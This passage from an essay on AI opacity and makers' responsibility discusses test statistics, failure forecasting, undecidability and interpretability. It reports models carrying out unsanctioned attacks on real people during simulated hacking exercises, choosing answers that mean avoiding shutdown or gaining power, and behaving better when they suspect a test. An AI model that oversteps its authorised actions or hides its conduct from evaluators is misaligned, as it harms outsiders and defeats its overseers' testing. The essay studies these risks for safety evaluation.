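| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | out of scope or harmful |
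| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

The last two models have the same score, but a maker should not treat them alike. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked impractical, so it might attack where attacking is easier. A tester who recorded only the scores would miss this.

Järviniemi and colleagues also showed that asking a model about an action is a poor substitute for observing what it does. They returned Mythos 5 to the point just before its original attack and added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes, indicating that the target was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more of these additions, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

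These audits give the testing view some of its best evidence. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that by September the Institute had run such tests on GPT-6 Astra before its public release and found more attacks than with earlier OpenAI models. Anyone who deploys that model for similar work can hardly call such an attack unforeseeable. However, UK AISI's *Incident Report* concedes that in July the Institute had not anticipated the extent and severity of the behaviour. Testers look for the kinds of harm that somebody has thought of, and until July this one had seemed largely theoretical.

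### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

When testers do look for a kind of failure and never see it, they can still calculate how common it might be. Suppose that a system fails with the same unknown probability p on every trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were high, a clean record would be very unlikely, so the tester can reject high values. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record has only a 5 per cent chance:

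(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After a million clean trials, the bound is therefore 3 failures per million. If people then use the system a billion times, the tests are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the maker would need three billion clean trials. Language models are usually tested far less than this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. After a thousand clean queries, the bound is three million failures per billion queries.

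Engineers ran into this limit long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered programs such as those that fly aircraft, which should fail less than about once in a billion hours. Showing this by the 3/n rule would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers. Engineers had hoped to do better by having separate teams write several versions of a program, so that the versions would rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli replied that confirming that the versions fail independently would take just as much testing.

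Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Strictly, the company would have to start again after any software change that might affect safety.

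Butler and Finelli discussed handwritten programs that people could read line by line. The limit therefore comes from the rarity of the failures and doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the mechanism.

The limit matters more when the harm is severe. A company can probably accept that 3,000 badly worded emails remain possible after a million clean trials, but not that 3,000 deaths do. In either case, it knows how much risk its tests have not ruled out, so it cannot plead ignorance of that risk if it releases the system. That seems enough to meet the knowledge condition on the weak reading, at least for the kind of failure the company tested for.

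The bound also depends on the testers noticing every failure and on the trials resembling real use. If the testers catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If users bring problems that the testers never thought to include, no number of clean trials can bound the failure rate on those problems.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

The 3/n rule counts each trial as a pass or a fail, which wastes information. A model might refuse two dangerous requests in a test, although it would comply with the first once in a hundred attempts and with the second once in a billion. Jones and colleagues measure this difference. They define the elicitation probability of a query as the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk tends to come from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and larger deployments will include more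 extreme ones. The method estimates how extreme they will get:

1. The researchers draw a sample of queries from the kind they expect in use and estimate the elicitation probability p of each. They either sample many answers or calculate directly how likely the model is to produce a particular harmful answer.
2. They convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of its rarity, where a query with rarity n is one that only 1 in n queries matches or exceeds.
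4. They extend the line to the number of queries they expect in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Emil Gumbel, which implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

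Suppose, for example, that the 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability p of 1 in 10,000, and the 1-in-1,000 query has one of 1 in 1,000. Going from 100 to 1,000 queries then multiplies −ln p by 3/4. If the pattern continues, the 1-in-10,000 query will have a probability of about 0.6 per cent, and the 1-in-100,000 query about 2 per cent. So a tester who had sent 1,000 queries, perhaps without getting one harmful answer, would expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that elicits a harmful answer about once in 50 attempts.

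Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and checked the forecasts against much larger samples of the remaining queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was less accurate. It also underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the extreme-value method.

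They also examined choices that no malicious user had asked for. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The average error rose to 0.14 in cases where no prompt in the sample had made the bad answer the more likely one. A maker most needs a forecast in these cases, because the test has given no warning.

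A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it may be good enough for a decision about release. A maker who learns that a deployment will probably produce between 10 and 1,000 harmful answers knows much more than one who has seen none in testing. The method gets round the 3/n bound by assuming a particular shape for the tail. That assumption held well in these experiments, which extended forecasts by up to three orders of magnitude, but forecasting from a thousand queries to a billion would mean relying on it over six orders of magnitude.

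Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries change, for example because attackers adapt. The method also works best for failures that become gradually more likely from one query to the next. Suppose a model misbehaved only when a query contained one particular phrase. If the sample did not include that phrase, the ten highest scores would show no sign of the misbehavior, and the line fitted to them would give a wrong forecast.

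### Predicting success on new tasks

Testers would have to extrapolate less from query to query if they could predict how a model will do on an untested task. An average test score is little help here. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, give the example of DeepSeek-R1, which scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition. That score does not help estimate the model's chance of solving a single problem from the competition, even one known to be easy.

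Their alternative is to describe tasks and models on the same scales. They wrote 18 rubrics, each of which rates one kind of demand a task makes, from 0 to 5 or above. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two measure how unusual a task is and how much work it involves. A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. The researchers then worked out a system's level on each scale from which questions it could answer. In their simplest illustration, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because the task demands 4 on the second scale and the system has only 2.

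They trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the demands of each question. Across 15 language models, it predicted individual results better than methods without such scales, and its advantage was clearest on unfamiliar tasks and tests. This comes close to foresight about individual cases, since a hospital could in principle check a request before passing it to a system and send it to a person instead if failure looked likely.

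However, the prediction is only about whether the system will succeed, and many harms do not come from a lack of ability. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger even though it was capable of avoiding this. Zhou and colleagues suggest extending the scales to tendencies that affect safety, but how much restraint a task requires may be much harder to rate than how much arithmetic it requires.

### When the next model is much more capable

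Evaluations describe the model tested, and results that UK AISI reported in December 2026 show how little they can reveal about its successor. The Institute's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, is a simulated company network for hacking exercises that took five months to build. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberate weak point for models to find. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while its two successors got in every time they completed a run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) puts the totals at 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. The Institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". The testers had switched off the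 models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start.

Part of the jump probably comes from how such tests are scored. A model breaks into a network only if it completes a long chain of steps, so a modest gain on each step can turn constant failure into constant success. If an attack takes 20 independent steps, a model that manages each with 85 per cent reliability will complete it about 4 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent reliability, the figure is about 82 per cent. The security company Irregular found much smaller differences between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on shorter tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that average success rose from 94 to 100 per cent in simulated network attacks and from 85 to 100 per cent in finding and exploiting flaws, but hardly changed in evading detection. Testers who track single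 steps may therefore anticipate a jump that would surprise those who track only whole attacks.

Even so, good testers can disagree about where a model's limits lie. Irregular concluded that the abilities it observed in GPT-6 Astra did not extend to fully hardened targets, but UK AISI saw the same model defeat a network with strong security controls. The difference in targets may explain the contrast, but a maker who had read only one of the reports would have judged the risk differently depending on which one it was.

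Sudden jumps in ability are a serious problem for anyone who infers a new model's limits from tests of an old one, but less so for a maker who tests the new model before release. While GPT-6.2 Astra was still in preparation, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it gave the model that rating at launch. UK AISI tested a version of the model in the week before launch. So in this case the maker knew about the ability in time to decide what to do about it. However, once every new model can defeat a test range, testers can no longer use it to tell which model is more dangerous, and UK AISI will presumably need another one.

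### Models that recognise a test

Testing has a more serious problem if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it then regarded as its best-aligned model, could recognise tests much more reliably than its predecessors. Researchers could not easily tell whether the model behaved well in general or only when observed.

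Anthropic's 2025 system card for Sonnet 4.5 describes how researchers identified patterns of internal activity connected with the suspicion that a situation was artificial. When they suppressed such patterns and reran tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, so at least some of its good conduct seems to have depended on the suspicion. Transformer adds that the researchers did not consider this malicious and compared it to people behaving better when they think someone cares. But a maker who wants to forecast harm needs to know what the model will do when unobserved, whatever its reasons.

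The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The share was highest in the scenarios that matter most for safety, such as those where the model might resist shutdown.

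A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can make the estimated limit on its failure rate far too low. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, that it suspects one in 99.9 per cent of trials, and that it almost never does so in ordinary use. A million clean trials then contain only 1,000 informative ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 3 in a thousand. Over a billion uses, that allows three million failures where the tester thought the limit was 3,000. The tester can't correct the figure without knowing in which trials the model suspected a test. Running more trials of the same kind doesn't help much, because only one in a thousand adds any information. More generally, Barez and colleagues point out that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its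 trainers want while its real aims differ.

UK AISI and Anthropic drew different conclusions about a case of this kind. In the simulated hacking exercises, Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in at most 1 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test of alignment, or whether a model reliably acts as intended. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in 2 per cent of runs, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. The researchers conclude that they cannot confidently attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment, since the newer models may have attacked less often because they recognised the test.

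Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, counts nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in the original exercise as including unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company suggests improved training may have contributed to the newer models' near-zero attack rate. This is compatible with UK AISI's position that nobody can yet tell how much training helped. Repeating the Sonnet 4.5 experiment on the newer models could help to settle the question. If researchers suppressed the models' suspicion and the attack rate stayed near zero, training would be the likelier explanation.

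A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so it may have thought some of its attacks were part of a game. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence. In July, Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated, although the target was a real person.

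A maker can reduce the problem by testing with records of real use, which are harder to distinguish from live use, or by monitoring the system after release. The Institute for Security and Technology wants control to rely more on staged release and monitoring during use than on testing beforehand. Jones and colleagues likewise suggest applying their forecasts to live traffic, where the maximum elicitation probability would show how close a model was coming to a failure. Such monitoring gives a maker good grounds for restricting or withdrawing a system, but only after the maker has decided to release it.

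## The view that full foresight is impossible in principle

Makers have to monitor systems after release partly because they cannot test every input beforehand. Some writers argue that no future method could let a maker predict everything a system will do. If they are right, nobody will achieve the foresight that the strong reading of the opacity premise requires. The weak reading requires only type-level foresight, so an argument against complete foresight may not affect it.

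### More prompts than anyone can test

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can receive 100,000¹⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰, different prompts of 100 tokens. If a billion computers had each tested a billion prompts a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 4 × 10³⁵. Nearly all of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts are gibberish, but even if only one in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts would remain. Testers can therefore try only a tiny fraction of the prompts users might type, and finding no harmful answers among them cannot prove that no prompt produces one.

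Testing is still useful, because the 3/n bound depends on the number of trials and not on the number of possible inputs, just as a pollster needs no larger sample in India than in Iceland. It is also possible to know something about all 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts without testing any of them. If a company adds a filter that deletes every digit from a model's answers, it can be certain that no prompt will make the system print a telephone number in digits. The number of possible prompts rules out exhaustive testing, but establishing a permanent limit also requires showing that proof cannot take the place of such testing.

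### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The best-known limit on proofs about programs is a theorem that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some programs finish and give an answer, while others run forever. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a work on AI and law, gives the example of a program that calculates a citizen's tax, which is no use unless it eventually stops with an amount. Turing showed that no program H can tell, for every program P and every input x, whether P will stop on x. The proof is short:

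1. Suppose that H exists, and that it outputs 1 if P stops on x and 0 if P runs forever.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of any program X, D runs H to find out whether X stops when its input is its own text. If H outputs 0, D stops. If H outputs 1, D enters an endless loop.
3. Now give D its own text. If D stops, H must have output 0, which means that D runs forever. If D runs forever, H must have output 1, which means that D stops. H is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

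Computer scientists call such a question undecidable. Rice's theorem extends the result from whether a program stops to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, conclude that no method can decide whether the outputs of an arbitrary AI model meet a given standard of alignment. Brennan (2023), in *AI Ethical Compliance is Undecidable*, reaches a similar conclusion about whether a system will always follow an ethical norm.

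*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting problem to dangerous machines. Its construction, which also appears in the 2016 version, runs a program T on an input I, cut off from the outside world so that T can do no damage. If T stops, a second routine starts and harms humans. The combined program therefore harms humans if and only if T stops on I. A method that could always determine whether a program will harm humans would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

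These theorems rule out a method that works for every possible program, but a maker needs to know about only one program and can choose which one to build. Brennan accepts that compliance is decidable for some systems on some inputs. Melo and colleagues point out that builders can assemble provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, builds on Alfonseca and colleagues to work out when it is logically possible to prove that an arbitrary machine will have a given trait, such as being moral or contained.

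A checker can also be useful without being right about every program, if it approves only the programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some that are harmless. In the example of Alfonseca and colleagues, a cautious checker would reject any program that contained a routine for harming humans, without determining whether the program would ever run it. A maker who uses such a checker loses some useful systems but can be certain that the approved ones are safe.

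### Why tools and memory make a difference

The behavior of a trained network on its own is decidable in principle. A language model reads a limited number of tokens, performs a fixed number of operations for each, and stops once its answer reaches a maximum length. Because the number of possible inputs is finite, someone with unlimited time could run the model on all of them and record the results. In practice, there are far too many inputs for anyone to do this.

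The problem returns if the model can run programs and store unlimited notes, because the whole system can then carry out any computation. Suppose a user tells an agent to run a program that searches for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, and to email a journalist if the search succeeds. Whether the agent will ever send the email depends on whether the conjecture is true, and nobody can discover that by studying the network's weights.

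Every real computer has finite memory, so the theorem never strictly applies to one. This helps little in practice, because a single gigabyte of memory has about 10 to the power of 2.4 billion possible states. A time limit helps much more. If the operator ends every task after a day, the agent will stop, and anyone can find out whether the search will succeed within that day by first running it for a day on an isolated machine.

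### The difficulty of verifying a network

Where a question does have an answer that a computer could find, the search may still take too long. The clearest results concern networks whose neurons apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with one input x and two neurons:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose a maker wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1 for x between 0 and 2. From 0 to 1, only the first neuron is active, and f(x) = x. From 1 to 2, both are active, and f(x) = 2 − x. Neither formula exceeds 1 on its interval, so the maker can prove the claim for infinitely many inputs by checking only two cases.

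The number of cases can double with every neuron, so a network with 300 neurons can have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of active and inactive neurons. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. You can quickly check whether a proposed input breaks the rule by running the network. But no method can find such an input quickly for every network unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

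The proof works by hiding logic puzzles inside a network. Let a, b and c each be 1 for true or 0 for false, and consider

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 0 if all three are false and 1 if at least one is true, so it computes "a or b or c". A network can compute many such clauses and add up the results, with a few extra neurons to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. Deciding whether any input makes the total reach the number of clauses is then the same as deciding whether the puzzle has a solution, the original NP-complete problem. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) lists related results. Deciding whether any allowed input leads to a given kind of output is NP-complete, and deciding whether various properties hold for every input is as hard as showing that such a puzzle has no solution. Some questions that also let the network's weights vary are probably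 harder still.

However, NP-completeness describes the difficulty of the hardest cases, and typical ones may be much easier. Engineers checking computer chips routinely solve very large logic puzzles of this kind, because puzzles from real designs have structure that a solver can exploit. Katz and colleagues used their own solver to prove properties of networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, and the solver had to examine far fewer than 10⁹⁰ cases.

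That is still far from a language model with more than a million neurons. Even with faster solvers, a verifier would need an exact statement of the property to prove, such as "if the intruder is far away, do not advise a turn", and nobody has an exact statement of "never give harmful medical advice". *The opaque law of artificial intelligence* (Calderonio, 2023) makes this point, drawing on Brennan, and adds that people can't define goodness, trust or fairness well in formal language. Verification can therefore give a maker certainty about a narrow rule, but the maker still has to judge whether the rule covers the harms that matter.

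### The difficulty of finding circuits

Interpretability researchers face a similar difficulty when they look for the part of a network that produces a behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied several versions of this search in multi-layer perceptrons, the type of network used in the MLP blocks of language models. In one version, the goal is to find a small sufficient circuit, which is a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is switched off. Trying every set is impractical, since even 50 neurons have about 10¹⁵ subsets.

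Adolfi and colleagues proved that the task is NP-complete for a single input. If the circuit has to match the network on all possible inputs, the task falls into a class that is probably harder. It remains hard even for networks with few layers. No fast algorithm can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest possible size, in any of the five senses of approximation they considered. Earlier, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) reported an even stronger kind of hardness result for circuits of simple threshold neurons.

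Other versions of the problem are easy. A researcher can quickly find neurons that fire strongly for every example of a concept and weakly for every counterexample. A researcher can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, one that reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it. Removing a network's neurons one by one in a fixed order must break the behaviour at some point, because the full network shows it and the empty one does not. A researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range where it could lie, which takes about 20 tests for a million neurons. The circuit may still contain many useless neurons, but the researcher knows at least one whose removal will disable it. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops automatic circuit discovery methods with provable guarantees.

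The gap between explaining a network on one input and explaining it on all inputs matters most for foresight. Adolfi and colleagues use it to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a test set but fails elsewhere. They also caution against relying too much on the distinction between hard cases and typical ones. In their view, the evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, though this remains possible. Even so, they write that their results should not stop researchers from trying to interpret networks, because researchers can often ask a more modest but still useful question.

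### When several mechanisms fit

Finding a circuit would not necessarily show how the network works. A network that detects whether exactly one of two switches is on might check that at least one is on and that they are not both on. It might instead check whether only the left one is on or only the right one is. Both procedures give the same answer in all four cases.

Researchers usually try to choose between such descriptions by intervening on the network, as in the swap of Texas for California, but this test may not single out one description. In small networks, different algorithms can pass it perfectly, and one algorithm can fit several parts of the same network equally well. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that researchers can also find different circuits for the same behaviour of a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

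How much this matters depends on whether the rival descriptions ever make different predictions. The two accounts of the switch detector never do, so a maker who wants to foresee its output can use either. Two rules for leap years do differ. One counts every year divisible by 4, and the other excludes century years unless they are divisible by 400. They agree on every year from 1901 to 2099 but disagree on 2100. A maker who tested a calendar program only on the years in that range and chose the wrong description would miss a real failure. The maker can avoid this by testing the program on 2100, without first knowing which rule is the true mechanism. Someone assessing a risk can therefore use any description that keeps predicting correctly, even if someone trying to understand the program may want a single correct explanation.

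### Opacity that no tool removes

If every arithmetical step is relevant, large networks easily meet Humphreys's definition of essential opacity, since no person could know all the steps. A model with 100 billion weights may perform about 200 billion operations to produce one token, and a person doing one operation per second would need more than 6,000 years to work through them.

Zednik notes, however, that Humphreys means practical impossibility, not logical impossibility. What is impossible in this sense depends on a person's time, money and computing power, so better analytic techniques can reduce it, although some systems may remain opaque even to the best techniques. A network's essential opacity matters for its maker's responsibility only if anticipating the harm requires following the steps that the maker cannot follow.

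Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes a kind of opacity that seems harder to remove. He starts from privacy. A bank customer may not know why a program refused her a credit card, although the bank could find out. Müller calls this shallow opacity. In standard opacity, the experts do not know either. In deep opacity, even experts with perfect knowledge of the present cannot know what the system might do. His main example is a database with all the names removed. An analyst can establish what today's methods reveal about the people in it, but not what a future method or a combination with another database might reveal. Researchers have repeatedly identified people in data that its owners had thought safe to publish.

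Müller's argument is about data, but it also applies to a company that publishes a model's weights. The company can test what the model does with existing tools, but not what it will do with tools that nobody has invented yet. Müller also concludes that "I cannot be responsible for what I cannot know". If that is right, deep opacity would sometimes excuse a maker, however careful the investigation.

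But Müller also describes a technique that guarantees some privacy even against future methods. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have taken an illegal drug. Each person secretly tosses a coin. Those who get heads answer truthfully, and those who get tails toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Users of the drug then say "yes" with probability 3/4 and everyone else with probability 1/4. If 35 per cent of the answers are "yes", the researchers can work out that about 20 per cent of people have taken the drug, since 2 × (0.35 − 0.25) = 0.20. Yet a single person's answer changes the odds that they took the drug by at most a factor of three, whatever method or additional data anyone uses later.

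The owner of an ordinary database cannot foresee every way of exploiting it, but could have collected the data in a form that limits all of them. Müller's principle should therefore excuse people only if they also had no reason to realise how much they did not know. A person who publishes medical records knowing that others have identified patients in such records is aware of the danger, even without knowing which method will succeed.

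### Predicting a network by running it

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its later states is to work through all the steps in between. A well-known example is Rule 30, which updates a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell turns black if exactly one of two conditions held in the previous step: its left neighbour was black, or at least one of the other two cells (itself and its right neighbour) was black. Starting from one black cell, this simple rule produces a pattern that looks largely random.

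A maker who has a deterministic network can predict exactly what an identical copy will do with an input by running the network on that input. This works even if large networks are irreducible, meaning that no shortcut formula can replace the computation from prompt to answer. Language models often choose tokens partly at random, but a maker who fixes the random numbers can reproduce these choices too, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the network is irreducible, predicting an answer costs as much as computing it, which may be a fraction of a cent.

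This also gives a kind of foresight about individual cases that the maker of a car or a drug rarely has. An operator can check a model's answer before it takes effect. If the answer tells a patient to take ten times the correct dose, the operator can find the error before the patient sees it. Matthias would reply that in many useful applications nobody has time to check. That may be true, but it casts doubt on the operator's control rather than on the network's predictability.

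Before release, nobody knows which inputs will arrive, so the 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts again limit what the maker can foresee. With an agent, the maker would also have to reproduce the environment it acts in. Even so, irreducible processes can have regular averages. A physicist who cannot follow the path of one air molecule can still calculate the pressure on the wall of a tank, and a maker may likewise know how often a model fails without having a shortcut for predicting any particular failure.

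### Predicting a cleverer agent

Another argument starts from intelligence instead of computation. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge held that people cannot foresee what minds much cleverer than their own will do. In chess, for example, an amateur who could predict a champion's every move could play those moves and would be as good as the champion. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned this into a proof by contradiction about superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. A person who could accurately predict all of its decisions could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, contrary to the assumption that the AI is more intelligent than any human.

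The amateur can nevertheless predict that the champion will win. Chess players even have a formula for it, in which a player rated D points above an opponent should score on average

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

points per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as ½. A lead of 800 rating points gives an expected score of 0.99. The amateur can also predict many single moves, for instance that the champion will recapture a queen if there is no reason not to. Yampolskiy's proof excludes only a person who could predict every decision unaided. It does not exclude someone who runs a copy of the machine, since having a copy does not make its owner any cleverer.

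Predicting a win requires knowing what counts as winning. The rules of chess define this, but nobody can be as sure what a trained model will try to achieve. If its aims are unknown, making it better at achieving them makes the result harder to foresee, and possibly much worse. Tests of a model's tendencies can reduce this uncertainty. UK AISI's simulated hacking exercises did so, even though the testers could not have predicted which commands a model would type.

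A machine's makers can foresee that it will cause harm even if it outperforms them. Suppose a company releases a system that it knows is better at breaking into networks than any defender is at protecting them, and a customer uses it to rob a bank. The company could have predicted that the system would get in, even though it could not have predicted how.

### From unpredictability to responsibility

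Complete foresight seems out of reach for anything as open-ended as a language model. There are too many possible prompts to test them all, and even if someone proved that the model follows a precise rule on every prompt, other kinds of harm would remain possible. On the strong reading, the opacity premise is therefore permanently true. But as Müller observes, people hardly ever know the full implications of what they do. Doctors don't know every effect a prescription will have, and nobody thinks this alone excuses them from responsibility. If responsibility required complete foresight, almost no one would be responsible for anything, whether or not AI was involved.

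The weak reading would be hard to defend if a careful maker could learn neither what kinds of harm to expect nor roughly how often they occur, but none of these results shows that. Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular systems, NP-completeness allows efficient solutions for many real networks, and the chess argument allows excellent forecasts of who will win. The results do imply that a maker cannot in general be certain of having found every kind of failure. Some harms may therefore surprise even a diligent maker. Showing that a particular harm was one of them requires examining what the maker tested and what others knew at the time, so no theorem can establish this in advance for all harms.

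In *The opaque law of artificial intelligence*, the legal scholar Calderonio uses the halting problem to defend human responsibility. The paper argues that a program that may loop forever is only executing commands. A child given an impossible task can protest or give up, but an AI has no will and has to keep going. On this view, the AI never acts, so responsibility must return to the human who started it. Calderonio proposes a legal fiction of continuity, under which a court would treat the result as if the human had brought it about directly, without tracing each step inside the black box.

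The theorem does not support this argument. Turing proved that no general checker can tell which programs stop, which has no bearing on whether a program has a will. A programmer can also add a time limit that makes a program give up on an impossible task, and Calderonio would hardly accept that this gives the program a will. If AI systems do not act, it must be for another reason.

Calderonio (2025), in *A Basis for Human Responsibility in Artificial Intelligence Computation*, presents a thought experiment, the Start Button Problem, that does not rely on the halting problem. A worker presses a button and an automated factory builds a car. One day a part is missing, and the robots make a substitute from other parts instead of stopping, producing a car that nobody designed. Calderonio holds that the robots did not decide anything, because they can neither refuse the command nor change the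 purpose that a human gave them. The worker is always a cause of what follows, but Calderonio does not think this is enough for blame. In Calderonio's view, the worker is at fault if they knew the part was missing or carelessly failed to check, but not if an animal stole it after the start despite reasonable precautions.

That leaves behaviour that nobody intended or could foresee. Calderonio argues that even then, someone who knows in advance that a system may produce unpredictable results is at least partly responsible for starting it. The impossibility results would then support holding makers and users responsible, because nobody who had read them could claim to have expected full predictability.

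Knowing only that something might go wrong doesn't make someone responsible for everything that follows. Parents know that their children will do things they cannot predict, and employers know the same about their staff, but they aren't responsible for everything those people do. Calderonio accepts that full responsibility may be too much where many people are involved or many steps come between pressing the button and the harm. On this account, the user answers for the choice to delegate and is judged on whether it was reasonable to give that task to a system known to be unpredictable. A court could decide that a hospital should not have let a chatbot set drug doses unsupervised, even if no one could explain how the chatbot arrived at the fatal dose.

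## The view that responsibility never required knowing the mechanism

Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, and courts still hold them responsible for choosing the wrong drug or dose. Some writers conclude that the opacity premise could be true without supporting Matthias's argument, because people can learn what a product does without learning how it works.

### What a drug maker has to prove

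In the United States, a company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new drug. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the FDA can refuse if the company has not tested the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods, if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is no "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it works. Congress added the last requirement in 1962, according to a Supreme Court opinion published by FindLaw. The company has to prove safety and effectiveness only for the uses on the drug's label.

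In a typical controlled trial, researchers assign patients at random to the drug or to a placebo, a dummy treatment. If the patients on the drug do much better, the drug is probably the reason. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, give the arithmetic behind the FDA's traditional demand for two trials. A useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of seeming to work in one trial, but only about a 6 in 10,000 chance (0.025 × 0.025) of seeming to work in both. A statistician can calculate this without knowing the drug's chemistry.

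No rule requires the company to explain why the drug works. The chemist Derek Lowe points out that a company can win approval without knowing the mechanism if its evidence of safety and efficacy is convincing enough. The federal labelling rules, published online in the eCFR, require the maker of an older drug to state on the label if the drug's mechanism is unknown.

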